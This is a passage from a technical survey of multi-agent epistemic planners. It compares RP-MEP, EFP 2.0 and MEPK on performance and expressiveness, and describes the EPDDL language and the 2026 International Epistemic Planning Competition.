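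RP-MEP slows down mainly as depth increases, while EFP 2.0 slows down mainly as plans get longer. RP-MEP spends most of its time on compilation, so its time hardly depends on the goal but rises about 20-fold from depth 1 to depth 2. EFP 2.0 takes only about a quarter longer at depth 2, but its time grows about 70-fold from a four-step plan to a six-step plan, or roughly eightfold per step. At that rate, a ten-step plan would take about five months.

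This growth is typical of EFP 2.0's breadth-first search, whereas classical heuristics guide RP-MEP's search. Because the planners differ in both how they store beliefs and how they search, the test cannot show that sets of literals are a better representation than graphs of worlds. Direct search has since improved. DAEDALUS, the planner by Bolander and colleagues, timed out far less often than EFP 2.0, and a learned heuristic reduced the number of states explored in most problem families. Those tests did not include RP-MEP.

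Removing the irrelevant facts made EFP 2.0 between 27 and 237 times faster. On the smallest depth-2 problem, it then needed about a tenth of RP-MEP's time. This is probably because each secret unknown to the other agents doubles the number of worlds, so four secrets need 16 worlds at the start while one needs only two, and because there are fewer secrets to tell at each step. Muise and colleagues think this kind of simplification is fairly easy to approximate automatically. Much of EFP 2.0's disadvantage therefore came from not removing irrelevant facts first. But it still took about 200 times as long as RP-MEP on the depth-1 problem with four goal conditions. RP-MEP was always run on the full problems, and its translation would also shrink if it left out irrelevant secrets.

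With eight agents, EFP 2.0 ran out of memory on every problem. RP-MEP solved the same problems on a weaker computer.

Muise and colleagues conclude that RP-MEP is faster by orders of magnitude on problems that other planners' languages can also express. Their evidence is six problems from one family, none nested deeper than 2, and the claim does not hold for the simplified problems at depth 2. In an older comparison by Le and colleagues that covers greater depths, RP-MEP was generally faster when nesting was shallow, and the EFP planners overtook it as depth increased. But those problems involved only knowledge, and that version of RP-MEP did not yet have always-known facts to keep its translations small. The depth at which other current planners would overtake the current RP-MEP is unknown.

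### RP-MEP against MEPK

MEPK seems the natural planner to compare with RP-MEP, because it allows lies, false beliefs and disjunction. Muise and colleagues tried it on their smallest Grapevine problem, which has four agents and a four-step plan. The problem description takes under 100 lines in RP-MEP's language and over 12,000 in MEPK's.

The difference comes from which inferences each planner makes automatically. MEPK works out the consequences of a belief, but it lacks RP-MEP's rules for mutual awareness and uncertain firing. In RP-MEP, these rules can trigger one another, and if a chain of inferences contains even one step that MEPK cannot make, the modeller has to write out the result. Muise and colleagues therefore converted their compiled problem into MEPK's language, mostly automatically, and found no natural way to shorten it.

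RP-MEP solved the problem in under a second, including compilation, whereas MEPK ran out of memory within seconds, with and without its heuristics. Muise and colleagues call this "by no means a fair comparison", since MEPK had to process a description written for a classical planner. MEPK's developers solved a Grapevine problem of their own, with four agents, two rooms and beliefs of depth 4, in 0.06 seconds. The failure is evidence that imitating RP-MEP's rules in MEPK takes a lot of memory, but it is weak evidence of how fast MEPK is on problems designed for it.

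A fair test would need problems that suit both planners, and Muise and colleagues doubt that any interesting ones exist. Problems that are easy to express in both planners' languages leave out the reasoning about "or" that MEPK handles well and the complicated effects that RP-MEP derives automatically. RP-MEP also lets public facts change during a plan but doesn't allow "or" in them, whereas MEPK allows "or" but keeps public facts fixed.

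### EPDDL, a common language

In January 2026, Burigana and Fabiano published the Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language (EPDDL), which covers all of DEL. MEPK's older input language has the same name but is a different language.

Planning researchers usually describe a planning task in two files. The *domain* contains what many problems share, such as the actions, and the *problem* contains the agents, the initial situation and the goal. EPDDL adds a third part, the *action type library*, which describes how agents can observe an action. Each action type is an event model with blanks. The type for private actions, for example, has the same structure as the model with *tell* and *nothing* in the running example. It leaves both events blank, but the second must have no precondition and no effect. Its arrows are labelled with two kinds of observer, *fully observant* and *oblivious*,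 instead of named agents.

To define the action in which Cara tells p in Room 1, the modeller fills the first blank with an event whose precondition is that Cara believes p, and the second with an empty event. A rule makes agents in Room 1 fully observant and all others oblivious. The planner applies this rule in the current state, so the one definition produces four different event models, depending on whether Ann, Bob, both or neither are in the room. With ten agents it would produce 2⁹ = 512. PG-EFP needed a separate action for each set of observers. The rule can also depend on what agents believe, which EFP's language does not allow.

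A library also lists requirements, which are optional features such as belief in preconditions or actions that change facts. The action types and requirements together define a fragment of DEL. Burigana and Fabiano give an example with two action types, public and semi-private, in which no agent can be oblivious. If everybody's beliefs are true at the start, they stay true, so no plan can reach the Grapevine goal in which Bob is wrong about Ann. A different library could allow private actions but restrict all events and observation rules to plain facts, which would make plan existence decidable for its problems.

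If developers state which fragment their planner handles, testers can identify problems that several planners can handle before running any tests, and then compare the planners on those problems.

Every EPDDL planner must support a very small fragment of the language in which the only actions are public announcements, formulas only join plain facts with "and", and no action changes a fact. If this definition is taken literally, a goal in the fragment is either true at the start or unreachable, because announcements cannot change the facts it refers to. A problem that needs a plan must therefore declare at least one further requirement, such as goals about belief.

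Burigana and Fabiano write that libraries can also describe several formalisms not based on DEL, because DEL contains fragments equivalent to them. They do not give the equivalences in their guideline. An equivalence would be hard to establish for RP-MEP, since Muise and colleagues leave the exact relation between their restricted problems and general epistemic planning to future work.

### The 2026 competition

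The International Epistemic Planning Competition was the first to use EPDDL. It took place in Dublin in the summer at ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning. *Epistemic Planning Competition @IPC* (Burigana, 2026) gives 30 April as the deadline for submitting planners and May and June as the months for the runs. The organisers planned to run the submitted code on problems the teams had not seen and to accept only bug fixes after the deadline, to prevent teams from tuning their planners to the test.

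The rules ranked planners by three measures, in this order:

1. **Correctness:** how many problems the planner solves correctly.
2. **Coverage:** how large a set of problems it can handle.
3. **Efficiency:** how little time and memory it uses.

Speed therefore mattered only when planners tied on the first two measures. A planner that solves shallow problems in milliseconds would rank below a slower one that solves a few more problems.

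Planners that do not use DEL could enter if their developers converted EPDDL into their own format. The organisers' toolkit, plank, makes this easier by checking an EPDDL description and writing out every concrete action in a simpler format.

For a translation like RP-MEP's, the conversion would work only partly. RP-MEP's condition for noticing an action can represent EPDDL's fully observant and oblivious agents, but not agents who see an action without its result, as in the envelope problem. EPDDL's short notation for initial states also uses statements that RP-MEP's literals cannot express, such as that everyone knows that Cara knows whether p is true. If a converter left such beliefs out, the planner could still find some plans, but it would miss others, and the competition's validator would reject any plan that worked only because of the missing information.

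DEPTH (DEL Epistemic Planner with Tier Heuristics) took second place at the first International Epistemic Planning Competition, according to LISV's *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*. Halim Djerroud developed the planner at LISV. It uses a new heuristic search strategy, but the announcement does not explain how the heuristic works or how many problems the planner solved.

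The winner's name, the scores and the list of entrants do not appear to be available in the usual public places, so it is unclear whether any translation-based planner took part. The organisers planned to release the planners, problems and related data after the competition, and to publish the teams' papers in the track's proceedings. DEPTH's place shows that a planner combining DEL with a heuristic can do well on unseen problems, but without the scores it does not show how such planners compare with translations.

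### What each family can express

The table compares the main families of planners by what they can represent and what usually limits them. The common knowledge entries refer to what a planner can represent or test, and the false belief entries include beliefs that become outdated.

| Family | "Or" inside beliefs | False belief | Common knowledge | Depth limit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
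| Translation into belief literals (RP-MEP) | no | yes, including lies | only of always-known facts | set before compilation | compilation, which grows exponentially with depth |
| Translation with initial states (Kominis and Geffner) | yes | no | of the initial possibilities and the actions | none | translation size, which grows exponentially with the number of independent unknown facts |
| Perspective functions (Hu and colleagues) | limited in the fast version | yes, in the later versions | yes, and common belief | none | many function calls, long histories and little guidance for the search |
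| Belief formulas (MEPK) | yes | yes, including lies | only permanent facts; more in its successor MEPC | none | long formulas and belief change at every step |
| Possible worlds (EFP 2.0) | yes | yes, but lies cannot override a listener's belief | yes | none | growing models and breadth-first search |
| Possible worlds with bounded depth (DAEDALUS) | yes | yes | no | raised during the search | number and size of states as the limit rises |
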